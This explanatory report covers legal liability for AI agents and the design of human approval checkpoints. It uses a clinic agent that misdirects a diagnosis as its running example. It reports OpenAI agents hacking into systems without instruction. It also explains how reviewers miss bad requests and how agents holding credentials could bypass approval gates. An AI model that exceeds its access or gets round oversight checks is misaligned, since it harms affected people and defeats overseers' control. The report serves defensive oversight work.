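The usual claim for careless harm is negligence, which has four elements. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, set them out at a discussion of rogue agents in October 2026 (reported in Keith, 2026, *Panel*). The table applies them to a claim by Patient B against the clinic.

| Element | What Patient B would argue | Useful evidence |
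|---|---|---|
| Duty | The clinic had to take reasonable care of its patients' records | The patient's registration |
| Breach | It let an agent match patients by name alone and email diagnoses unchecked | The agent's settings and any record of who approved them |
| Causation | The missing check led to the disclosure | The log of steps 6 to 15 |
| Damage | The insurer raised the patient's premium | The insurer's letter and its reasons |

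In a civil case such as *Moffatt*, the person suing must show that each element is more likely true than not. Duty would be the easiest element for Patient B to establish. Damage could be difficult if the patient suffered only distress, because courts are often reluctant to compensate distress alone in negligence. Patient B might then do better under privacy law.

The clinic holds most of the evidence about breach and causation. If it has deleted the log, the patient may have only the insurer's copy of the email. The email proves the disclosure, and a court might infer from it that the clinic was careless. It would be much less useful against the vendor, because it does not show whether the fault lay in the vendor's software or the clinic's settings.

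Missing evidence can also hurt the company that should have kept it. Air Canada argued that its contract terms protected it, but this defence failed because the airline did not produce the relevant terms. It also disputed Moffatt's figures without offering evidence of the correct fare, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have supported the airline (an adverse inference).

Tribunals draw this inference only if the company has no good explanation for the gap. A clinic that routinely deletes logs after 30 days to protect its patients has a better explanation than one that deletes them after a complaint. But the first clinic might still be unable to prove that the vendor's software confused the two patients, and could have to pay the vendor's share of the damages as well as its own.

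The lack of human review helps Patient B prove breach, because a clerk could have compared two dates of birth in a minute. But the patient must also show that a review would probably have prevented the disclosure. If the clinic could prove that its clerks approved nearly every request they saw, it could argue that a clerk would have approved this one too, though the same evidence would suggest that the clinic was careless.

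A record of a review can be worse for the clinic than no record, for example if it shows that the clerk saw two different dates and approved the message anyway. A careless organisation therefore has some reason to keep few records. Several European rules counteract this incentive.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier ones.

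Liability under the directive falls mainly on manufacturers. For the clinic's agent, the manufacturer is the vendor, and the model developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor or developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

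An outsider would struggle to prove this about an AI agent, so the directive makes it easier in several steps:

1. **Disclosure.** If the injured person has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. **A presumption of defect.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
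3. **A presumption of causation.** Once the person has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind is typical of such a defect.
4. **Help with complex technology.** Proof may remain excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly for technical reasons. The person then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

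The company can rebut each presumption. It also cannot disclose records it doesn't have, so a vendor whose agent never recorded the search at step 6 might avoid the presumption that follows from withholding evidence. The patient could still turn to the fourth step, because the missing record would make the defect harder to prove.

But the directive would probably not help Patient B. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover a breach of privacy alone or a purely financial loss, such as a higher premium. Patient B would have a claim if the disclosure caused a diagnosable psychological illness. The directive would better fit a person whose agent deleted the family photographs on a home computer.

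It also does little about the clinic, which used the agent but did not make it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, including some against users of AI.

### The GDPR and the duty to demonstrate compliance

Patient B's best claim in the EU is probably under the GDPR, which already applies. The clinic is the controller because it decides why and how its patients' data is used. Article 5(2) requires the controller to follow the regulation's principles and be able to show that it does. If the clinic has no logs, test results or record of any review, it may be unable to show that it kept patients' data secure, even before anything goes wrong.

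This duty also affects claims for compensation. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the controller has to prove its security measures were appropriate. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient would have to prove they were inadequate. Patient B would still need to prove actual damage, but the GDPR covers distress, and the court accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough.

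Article 82 also lets Patient B collect the full amount from either the clinic or the vendor if both are responsible for damage from the same use of data. Whichever pays can recover the other's share. If the jury's $10,000 award had been a €10,000 award under the GDPR, the clinic rather than the patient would have lost money when the vendor disappeared. A vendor that handles data only on the clinic's behalf is liable only if it broke the rules that apply to such companies or went outside the clinic's lawful instructions.

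The GDPR does not require a person to approve every email. The clinic could rely instead on software that blocks emails with mismatched dates of birth, but it would need records showing that the software worked.

### The EU AI Act: logs, oversight and deployers

The AI Act imposes more specific duties, but mainly on high-risk systems. A system's classification depends on its purpose, not on whether it is an agent, and there are two main groups:

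- **Listed uses** include selecting job applicants, judging whether people are creditworthy and setting prices for life and health insurance. A system in this group can escape the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task, or otherwise poses no significant risk, and does not profile people.
- **Regulated products** are those that an independent body must check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The group also includes AI that serves as a safety component in such a product.

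The clinic's billing agent probably belongs to neither group. If the insurer used an agent to set a premium based on Patient B's diagnosis, that agent would probably be high-risk. The Act would then require logs and human oversight for the insurer's agent, but not for the clinic's agent, which disclosed the diagnosis.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system and a design that helps the people overseeing it understand its limits, resist over-relying on it and disregard its output when necessary. Except in its special rule for biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action beforehand, so a deployer could comply without any approval gates.

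Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Some problems take longer than that to detect. If Patient B complained about the insurer's agent seven months after it set the premium, the insurer might already have lawfully deleted the log.

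None of these duties applies yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the insurer must be able to demonstrate its compliance with the GDPR.

A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine does not go to the people harmed, and the Act gives them no right to compensation. A breach could still help someone's claim under the Product Liability Directive if the duty was a safety rule meant to prevent the harm they suffered.

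### Proposed laws after the OpenAI incidents

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and entered the Medicare statistics portal although no one had told them to. Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. As Dickinson Wright points out, it is hard to attribute that intention to a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

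On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable* describes two main rules. The first would apply parts of the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. The second would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.

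The second rule is clearer because a court can examine what the developer knew and did. The first depends on the meaning of "recklessly". Recklessness normally means that a person consciously ignored a risk, and a court cannot easily apply that test to software. Hawley described the plan more simply before the announcement, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Under that version, a court would judge the clinic manager's decisions rather than the agent's.

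The bill was still pending in November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new restrictions on AI. Speakers at the October discussion Keith covered also warned against assuming that a developer has a criminal state of mind just because its agent acted unlawfully. Even if the bill passes, it would not help Patient B, because it deals with hacking and the clinic's agent used access it had permission to use.

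Senator Mark Warner introduced another, similarly named bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It mainly concerns the access that online platforms must give to agents acting for their users. But an earlier draft would have required providers of such agents to keep real-time records that users can review, and to accept duties of care that no contract could waive, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*.

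Australia has gone further politically but has not yet changed its law. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. He told reporters that they included requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

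According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a Guardian article, the review asked the government to *consider* mandatory reporting within set time limits, which seems weaker than the headline. Nobody has announced how long companies would have. Until a law passes, companies can decide whether to notify anyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

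The government will also consider a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable measures to prevent an AI model from causing harm. Prosecutors would not need to prove intent, only that safeguards were missing. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's agent broke no existing Australian law, but no court has tested this. The police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to the same article, companies that report promptly will probably receive some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to disclose violations they find.

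### What contracts can and cannot change

Companies usually divide responsibility by contract long before a court does. Meta's Commercial Terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, say that AI features may make mistakes and that business customers are "solely responsible" for the risks. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes this clause and describes related terms for Meta's AI business agents. These require the customer to indemnify Meta, covering its losses and legal fees, if someone brings a claim over the customer's use of an agent. They also exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and several other kinds of loss, as far as the law permits.

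Customers have little chance to negotiate. Meta treats a business that keeps using its products as having accepted its terms, and tells businesses that disagree to stop using them. The National Law Review objects that Meta builds and controls the model, while the customer bears the consequences despite having the least view of how it works. But the customer chooses what the agent may do and is often the only party that knows its own patients or clients. The clinic, for example, could not have retrained the model, but it could have required a matching date of birth.

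Similar language has been common for some time. OpenAI's business terms from 2024 make customers "solely responsible" for their use of the model's output and for checking that it is accurate, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". A clinic that accepted such terms and let its agent run unchecked would find it harder to recover money from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* also forbids customers from using its services in ways that violate other people's rights, so a wrongful disclosure could put the customer in breach of contract.

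The terms for agents may be becoming more explicit. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a summary of changes to online terms, states that since 30 September 2026 OpenAI has required people who deploy its autonomous agents to set limits and monitor what the agents do, and has made them liable for the agents' transactions. If that summary is accurate, running such an agent unsupervised would breach the terms.

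Providers sometimes accept part of the risk. OpenAI's *Service Terms* promise enterprise customers an indemnity for certain claims over the model's output, but it is designed for intellectual property disputes, not for a diagnosis sent to the wrong insurer. Customers can also occasionally get terms changed. On 10 November, OpenAI published terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub that appeared to make businesses give up a wide range of claims against it. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that eight days later, after journalists asked questions, OpenAI limited the waiver to claims connected with a business's own agent.

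These clauses bind only the parties that agreed to them. Patient B never signed the clinic's contract with its vendor, so that contract cannot take away the patient's right to sue either company. The Product Liability Directive expressly bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. A contract also cannot relieve the clinic of its duties as controller under the GDPR, because those depend on who actually decides how the data is used.

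The contract does affect who finally pays. Suppose a court finds the clinic and the vendor both liable for €10,000, and Patient B collects all of it from the vendor. If their contract makes the clinic solely responsible and includes an enforceable indemnity, the vendor can claim the €10,000 back from the clinic. If the clinic is insolvent, the vendor will recover little or nothing, but Patient B keeps the money.

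## Do people at checkpoints catch the mistakes?

Patient B's negligence claim against the clinic depends partly on whether a billing clerk reviewing the email at step 15 would have noticed the mismatched dates of birth. In experiments, reviewers have approved many requests they should have rejected, in one case more than 80% of them.

### Why a reviewer may approve a bad request

One reason is the number of requests. The clinic's agent completes 200 tasks a day, each with 40 steps, so a clerk who had to approve every step would receive 8,000 requests a day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 16 seconds per decision with a simple approval prompt. At that speed, the clerk would need almost 36 hours to answer one day's requests.

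People can also stop reading requests closely long before they run out of time. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about its coding agent.

An approval request may also leave out a fact the reviewer needs. Anthropic's article describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the system, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt showing only that job's name would not have revealed that the agent was guessing. The clinic's clerk would have the same problem without the original invoice.

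Past success makes careful review harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it. Some of this trust is reasonable, because after 1,000 correct matches in a row the next one is probably correct too. But the clerk may have unknowingly approved several wrong matches, since a misdirected diagnosis produces no error message. She would then think the agent is more reliable than it is.

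Reviewers can spot some harms only by looking at several steps together. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer who sees only the final request has no reason to refuse it.

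### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code normally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's article on auto mode says users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve requests by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show this. If 97% of requests are sound, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Suppose the clinic's agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. One clerk reads every request carefully, while another reads none and rejects 3% at random:

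| | Careful clerk | Clerk who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests rejected, out of 30 | 30 | About 1 |
| Sound requests rejected, out of 970 | 0 | About 29 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

To tell these clerks apart, the clinic needs to know what share of bad requests each clerk rejects. It also needs to know what share of sound requests each clerk rejects, because a clerk could stop every mistake by refusing everything.

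The 97% also leaves out actions for which users had switched off the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. An organisation may therefore believe its staff are approving an agent's actions when they have turned off most of the prompts.

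Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval, so they do not approve everything automatically. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent intends to do. However, users can reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans.

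### How many bad requests do people reject?

Anthropic's announcement also describes an experiment that tested whether people catch dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

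The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

In this experiment, people added little as a second check because they rarely noticed problems that the software missed. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of them. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

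Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time.

If the clinic's clerk did no better than the testers, she would catch about one of the six wrong matches that an agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 would make in a month. Her catch rate may differ from theirs, though. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful. They also knew that the company was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful.

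Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was explaining why auto mode should replace manual approval as the default. The announcement also omits one of the two numbers needed to judge the testers' performance, the share of sound requests they rejected.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings. If people preferred manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

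Careful human review may still help. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and Anthropic conceded that a person who carefully checked every action might lose protection by switching to it. The company recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A clerk who reads five important requests a week may do much better than a tester who has just seen 50 routine ones, but the experiment did not test this.

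### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code use. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the share of turns rising from about 5% to around 9%.

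The first trend could mean that users become less careful. After hundreds of sessions without a serious problem, they may trust the agent with work they would once have checked. That would be automation bias if their trust grew faster than the evidence for it.

Anthropic instead interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this interpretation, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably not interrupt more often.

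But users who approve each action can also stop the agent by rejecting a request. If the study did not count those rejections as interruptions, some of the rise may come from users interrupting the agent where they would otherwise have rejected a request. An interruption can also come too late to prevent an irreversible action, like the email at step 15.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's study, includes another explanation. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions, leaving a more trusting group.

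Both interpretations can be true. A user might watch closely for mistakes that break her code but pay little attention to what the agent sends elsewhere. To find out whether monitoring works, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users stop in time, which the interruption rate does not show.

### Do reviewers decide better when they see the consequences?

If reviewers approve bad requests because they lack information, a better approval screen should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in November 2026. They assigned 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. Each person made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests were malicious, meaning that they would have done something the user had forbidden.

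The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth used the same facts as the log to describe the action's overall effect. In the auditor example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice data and would now send it to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

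| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Approvals of malicious requests fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points with the statement of consequences.

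That last improvement is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement reduced bad approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may not have helped. People decided somewhat faster with the statement than with the log, but took about twice as long as with the short description.

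The statement also didn't help with some of the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of events over several steps. In these cases, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. The researchers suggest that one statement may be too short to explain how information passed through several files.

The result was more encouraging for the broader group of violations that a reviewer could recognise only from earlier events. People approved 22 of 80 such requests with the statement and 29 of 80 with the log. These groups are small and overlap, so the experiment can't establish which kinds of violation the statement helps people catch.

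The volunteers were not professional reviewers, and they worked through invented cases in which the statement of consequences was always correct. In real use, software has to work out the consequences and may get them wrong. At the clinic, a statement based on the agent's notes would repeat the wrong match and give the clerk a clear reason to approve it. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose a further study in which some statements are wrong.

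People also had good reason to be suspicious, because half the requests were malicious. With the statement of consequences, they rejected about 76% of malicious requests and 14% of sound ones. If only one request in 100 were malicious, the same rates would produce about 18 mistaken rejections for every correct one. Someone whose rejections were nearly always mistaken would probably start approving more requests, and would then miss more of the malicious ones.

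### Do people notice when an agent discloses private information?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) write in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that research has found human oversight "largely ineffective" at identifying and preventing privacy harms. Only one of the three user studies they cite clearly supports such a strong conclusion.

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) surveyed 300 adults in the United States. Each participant wrote a message for an everyday situation and then read an AI agent's version, which always included information that a common privacy norm would protect. In one case, a friend asked for help with a job opportunity, and the agent's reply revealed another candidate's traumatic experience.

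Participants said whether they preferred their own message, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers did not mention privacy until after this choice. Almost half of participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's message or thought both were good.

The participants then rated how harmful each disclosure would be, so the researchers could judge the messages by each person's own standards. On average, people's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the information they considered harmful to share. The messages they chose disclosed 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's version counted as choosing it, and 55.0% if "both are good" also counted. The higher figure is more relevant to an approval gate, because a clerk who thinks the agent's message is good will approve it.

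Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's message and gave privacy as a reason. Others kept their own version for unrelated reasons, such as its more personal tone. They prevented a disclosure but may not have noticed it, and they might have approved the same disclosure in a message they liked better.

The share of people who mentioned privacy concerns about using such an agent rose from 15.3% before they read its message to 36.7% after the researchers explained the disclosures. AI models can also recognise private information but fail to withhold it. A reviewer deciding whether a message is "good" may likewise focus on its tone and completeness.

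The study probably doesn't give the exact failure rate of a real checkpoint. Nobody sent the messages, and participants could not edit the agent's version, whereas a real reviewer might delete the sensitive sentence. Some participants may have rated a disclosure as harmful only because the researchers had drawn attention to it. But writing their own message first may have made participants more careful than someone who sees only the agent's draft.

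*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the second study cited by Mireshghallah and Li, asked 39 people to complete web tasks themselves rather than oversee an agent. The web pages contained various traps, including a privacy policy that made it seem legitimate to collect sensitive data unrelated to the task. All but one of the participants agreed to such a policy.

This result suggests that a reviewer may miss something harmful in a long document. It does not show how often people would miss it while supervising an agent, because the participants were trying to finish their own tasks. A clerk whose only job was to check the policy might read it more closely.

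The third study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), points partly in the opposite direction. It examined web pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Some participants used the pages themselves, while others watched an agent use them and could take control at any time.

Supervised agents often did better than people working alone. Participants avoided harmful default settings in 80.0% of cases when they supervised an agent, compared with 33.3% when they did the task themselves. On pages that pressured users to disclose information, the avoidance rate was 50.0% with an agent and 25.0% without one.

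Participants avoided ten of the 16 dark patterns more often with a supervised agent, four equally often and two less often. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, but four of those are patterns that everyone avoided in both conditions. The percentages also appear to be based on only about a dozen people per pattern, and some of the improvement may have come from the agent rather than its supervisor.

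People often avoided a trap without recognising it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This caution can prevent harm, but only if the agent does something that looks wrong, and at the clinic an email to an insurer would have looked routine.

Supervising an agent also made people slightly less aware of the manipulation. Asked whether they had noticed it, supervisors answered "no" in 66% of responses, compared with 59% for people working alone. Several supervisors looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. A clerk who watched the clinic's agent open Patient B's record could make the same mistake by checking the details in that record and never looking for another patient with the same name.

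## Where should checkpoints go, and what should each one record?

A reviewer who misses some mistakes can still make a task much more likely to succeed. The benefit depends on the share of mistakes she catches and whether the agent can redo the faulty work.

### What review adds to the arithmetic

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time. Suppose a person reviews each block of 10 steps, catches a share d of the faulty blocks, and sends those back for the agent to redo. The agent gets a block right with probability b = 0.99^10, or about 90.4%.

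A block can end up correct in two ways. Either the agent gets it right at the first attempt, or it makes an error, the reviewer catches it and a later attempt succeeds. If S is the probability that a block is correct once the reviewer has passed it, then S = b + (1 − b)d × S, which rearranges to:

S = b / (1 − (1 − b)d)

The whole task succeeds if all ten blocks are correct, which has probability S^10.

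| Share of faulty blocks caught | Chance that a passed block is correct | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 37% |
| 13.6% | 91.6% | 42% |
| 30% | 93.1% | 49% |
| 90% | 99.0% | 90% |

Testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, ten reviews would raise the chance of success by only about five percentage points.

The quality of reviews matters more than their number. If the reviewer catches 90% of faulty blocks, a single review after step 100 gives an 85% chance of success. Frequent reviews mainly save work, since the agent would take about 109 steps on average with a review every 10 steps, compared with 233 with one review at the end. These figures assume that the reviewer catches the same share of faulty blocks whatever their length, but long blocks are harder to check and frequent requests tire reviewers.

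The formula also assumes that retries are independent, with the agent having a 90.4% chance of getting the block right each time. But if a clerk rejected the work of the clinic's agent without explaining why, the agent could match the invoice by name again. If an agent always repeated its mistake, a reviewer who missed one faulty block in ten would eventually approve it, so review would not prevent the error. The clerk therefore has to give a reason for the rejection or correct the match herself.

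Finally, the formula leaves out false alarms, where the reviewer rejects sound work. These mostly add time. If the same reviewer also rejected 10% of sound blocks, overall success would fall only from 90% to 89%, but the agent's average workload would rise from 109 steps to 121.

### How far apart should reviews be?

Suppose a review costs as much as C steps of the agent's work and errors occur at a rate of e per step. Nobody notices an error until the next review, which catches every error, and the agent then redoes the whole block. With k steps between reviews, each step carries two extra costs:

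- **Reviewing** costs C/k, because k steps share the cost of one review.
- **Redoing** costs about ek. A block contains an error with a probability of about ek, and redoing it takes k steps, so the expected cost is ek² per block, or ek per step.

The total is C/k + ek. Longer gaps reduce the cost of reviewing but increase the cost of redoing. The total is lowest when its derivative, −C/k² + e, is zero, which gives:

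k = √(C/e)

If a review takes as much work as four steps and the agent makes an error in one step in 100, the best spacing between reviews is √(4/0.01) = 20 steps. Reviews and redone work then add 0.4 steps' worth of work for each step of the task. The exact spacing isn't critical, since reviewing every 10 or every 40 steps raises that figure only to 0.5. If the calculation also allows for redone blocks that fail again, the best spacing is 18 steps.

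Because of the square root, the best spacing grows more slowly than the agent's reliability. If errors became ten times rarer, the best spacing would increase only about threefold, from 20 steps to 63.

At the clinic, this formula would place reviews after steps 20 and 40. A clerk who found the wrong match at step 20 could prevent the false correction at step 30, but the insurer would already have received Patient B's diagnosis at step 15. The formula fails here because it assumes that, at worst, the agent will have to repeat a block after an error, but repeating step 15 would not retract the email.

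An irreversible action therefore needs an approval gate immediately before it, wherever it falls in the schedule. A gate several steps earlier would be less useful, because the agent could still change the message or recipient after the clerk approved them.

Such a gate is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs to run. Suppose one in 1,000 of the clinic's emails contains the wrong patient's diagnosis, each review costs €1 of a clerk's time and the clerk catches 90% of the mistakes. The gate is then worthwhile if a wrong disclosure does more than about €1,100 of harm on average. If the clerk catches only 13.6%, the average harm must exceed about €7,400. The clinic pays for the reviews but patients bear much of the harm, so a clinic that counts only its own losses will put in too few gates.

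### Placement by consequence

A deployer can sort an agent's actions into three groups according to what would happen if they were wrong.

| Treatment | When it fits | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | The action affects nothing outside the task, or a person can easily undo it | Searching records, drafting an email |
| Act and notify | The action changes something that others use, but a named person can reverse it in time | Filing the correction at step 30 |
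| Wait for approval | Nobody can undo the action, or a mistake would do serious harm | Sending the diagnosis at step 15 |

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes similar settings in the Claude apps, where users can allow an action, require approval for it or block it. Someone might let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Blocking suits actions that no clerk should approve, such as emailing the clinic's entire patient database.

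Gates on irreversible actions need not produce many requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% irreversible. If that share applied to the clinic's 8,000 daily steps, a clerk would receive 64 requests a day. The real number could easily be higher, because almost half of the actions in the study were software engineering, whereas the clinic's agent may email an insurer in every task. The 0.8% figure is also uncertain because a language model made the judgements without seeing the full sequence around each action.

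Whether an agent's action needs approval depends on what it sends and where, as well as on the tool it uses. An email containing a diagnosis needs a clerk's approval, but an emailed appointment reminder does not. Auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's coding agent, takes into account where code is being sent. According to Anthropic, sending code to a team's private repository can be routine, while sending the same code to a public one would be a leak.

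Sorting actions by their own consequences can also miss the step where a mistake begins. The match at step 6 belongs in the "act freely" group, since a clerk could correct it in moments, but it determines whose diagnosis the agent sends at step 15. If the approval screen at step 15 showed only the email, Patient B's record and the insurer's address, the clerk would see no mismatch. The screen also needs to show the original invoice, with its date of birth next to the one in the patient record.

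If the clinic put a gate at step 6, it would still need the one at step 15, because the agent might make a mistake between the two. It is simpler to show the clerk the evidence for the match at step 15 and ask her to check the match and the email together. If she finds a mismatch, the agent has to discard the match as well as the email. Otherwise it will still file the false correction at step 30.

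*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a gate. LangGraph is a tool for arranging an agent's work as a network of steps and decisions. In the example, a user asks whether a company can immediately dismiss an employee for expense fraud. The system drafts an answer, rates the risk as high and pauses. A reviewer sees the draft, the risk rating and the relevant passages of company policy, and the system continues only once it receives her decision.

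That information suits a question about policy, but the same three items would not help at the clinic. The draft email would look correct, the risk rating would be high for every diagnosis, and the privacy policy would allow the clinic to send insurers the information they need. None of them would show that the invoice belonged to someone else. A deployer has to choose the evidence for each checkpoint by asking which earlier facts the action depends on.

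### Guarded Commits: tying the approval to the action

Even a careful approval may fail to control what the agent does. If the approval is only a click in a separate program and the agent holds the password to the email account, the agent could send a different version of an email from the one a clerk approved, or bypass the approval step entirely.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design that ties each approval to the evidence the reviewer saw, the exact action and the authority to perform it. At the clinic, it would work like this:

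1. **Removing the agent's access.** The clinic gives the email password to a small program called an adapter. The agent can ask the adapter to send a message but cannot send one itself.
2. **Fixing the evidence.** The software saves a copy of everything the clerk will see, including the email, the invoice and the patient record.
3. **Recording the decision.** The clerk approves, edits or rejects the email. The software adds her decision to a ledger, a record that it can extend but not rewrite. The entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the email that changes if anyone alters the text.
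4. **Checking before sending.** The adapter compares the ledger with the email it is about to send. If anything fails to match, it blocks the email and the request goes back for review.

In the final step, the adapter checks four conditions. The agent must have gone through the required approval before reaching the action. The decision must be based on the version of the clinic's rules that the software locked at the start of the process. The email must match its hash, so if the clerk changed a sentence, only her version can go out. And if the approval came from an earlier decision or an automatic rule, it must meet conditions the clinic set in advance.

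Permission prompts in coding agents usually block a command until the user approves it, but leave no record of the approval for an adapter to check. Bindschaedler and colleagues also point out that these agents can typically access the user's own credentials when running commands, so an agent could bypass the adapter.

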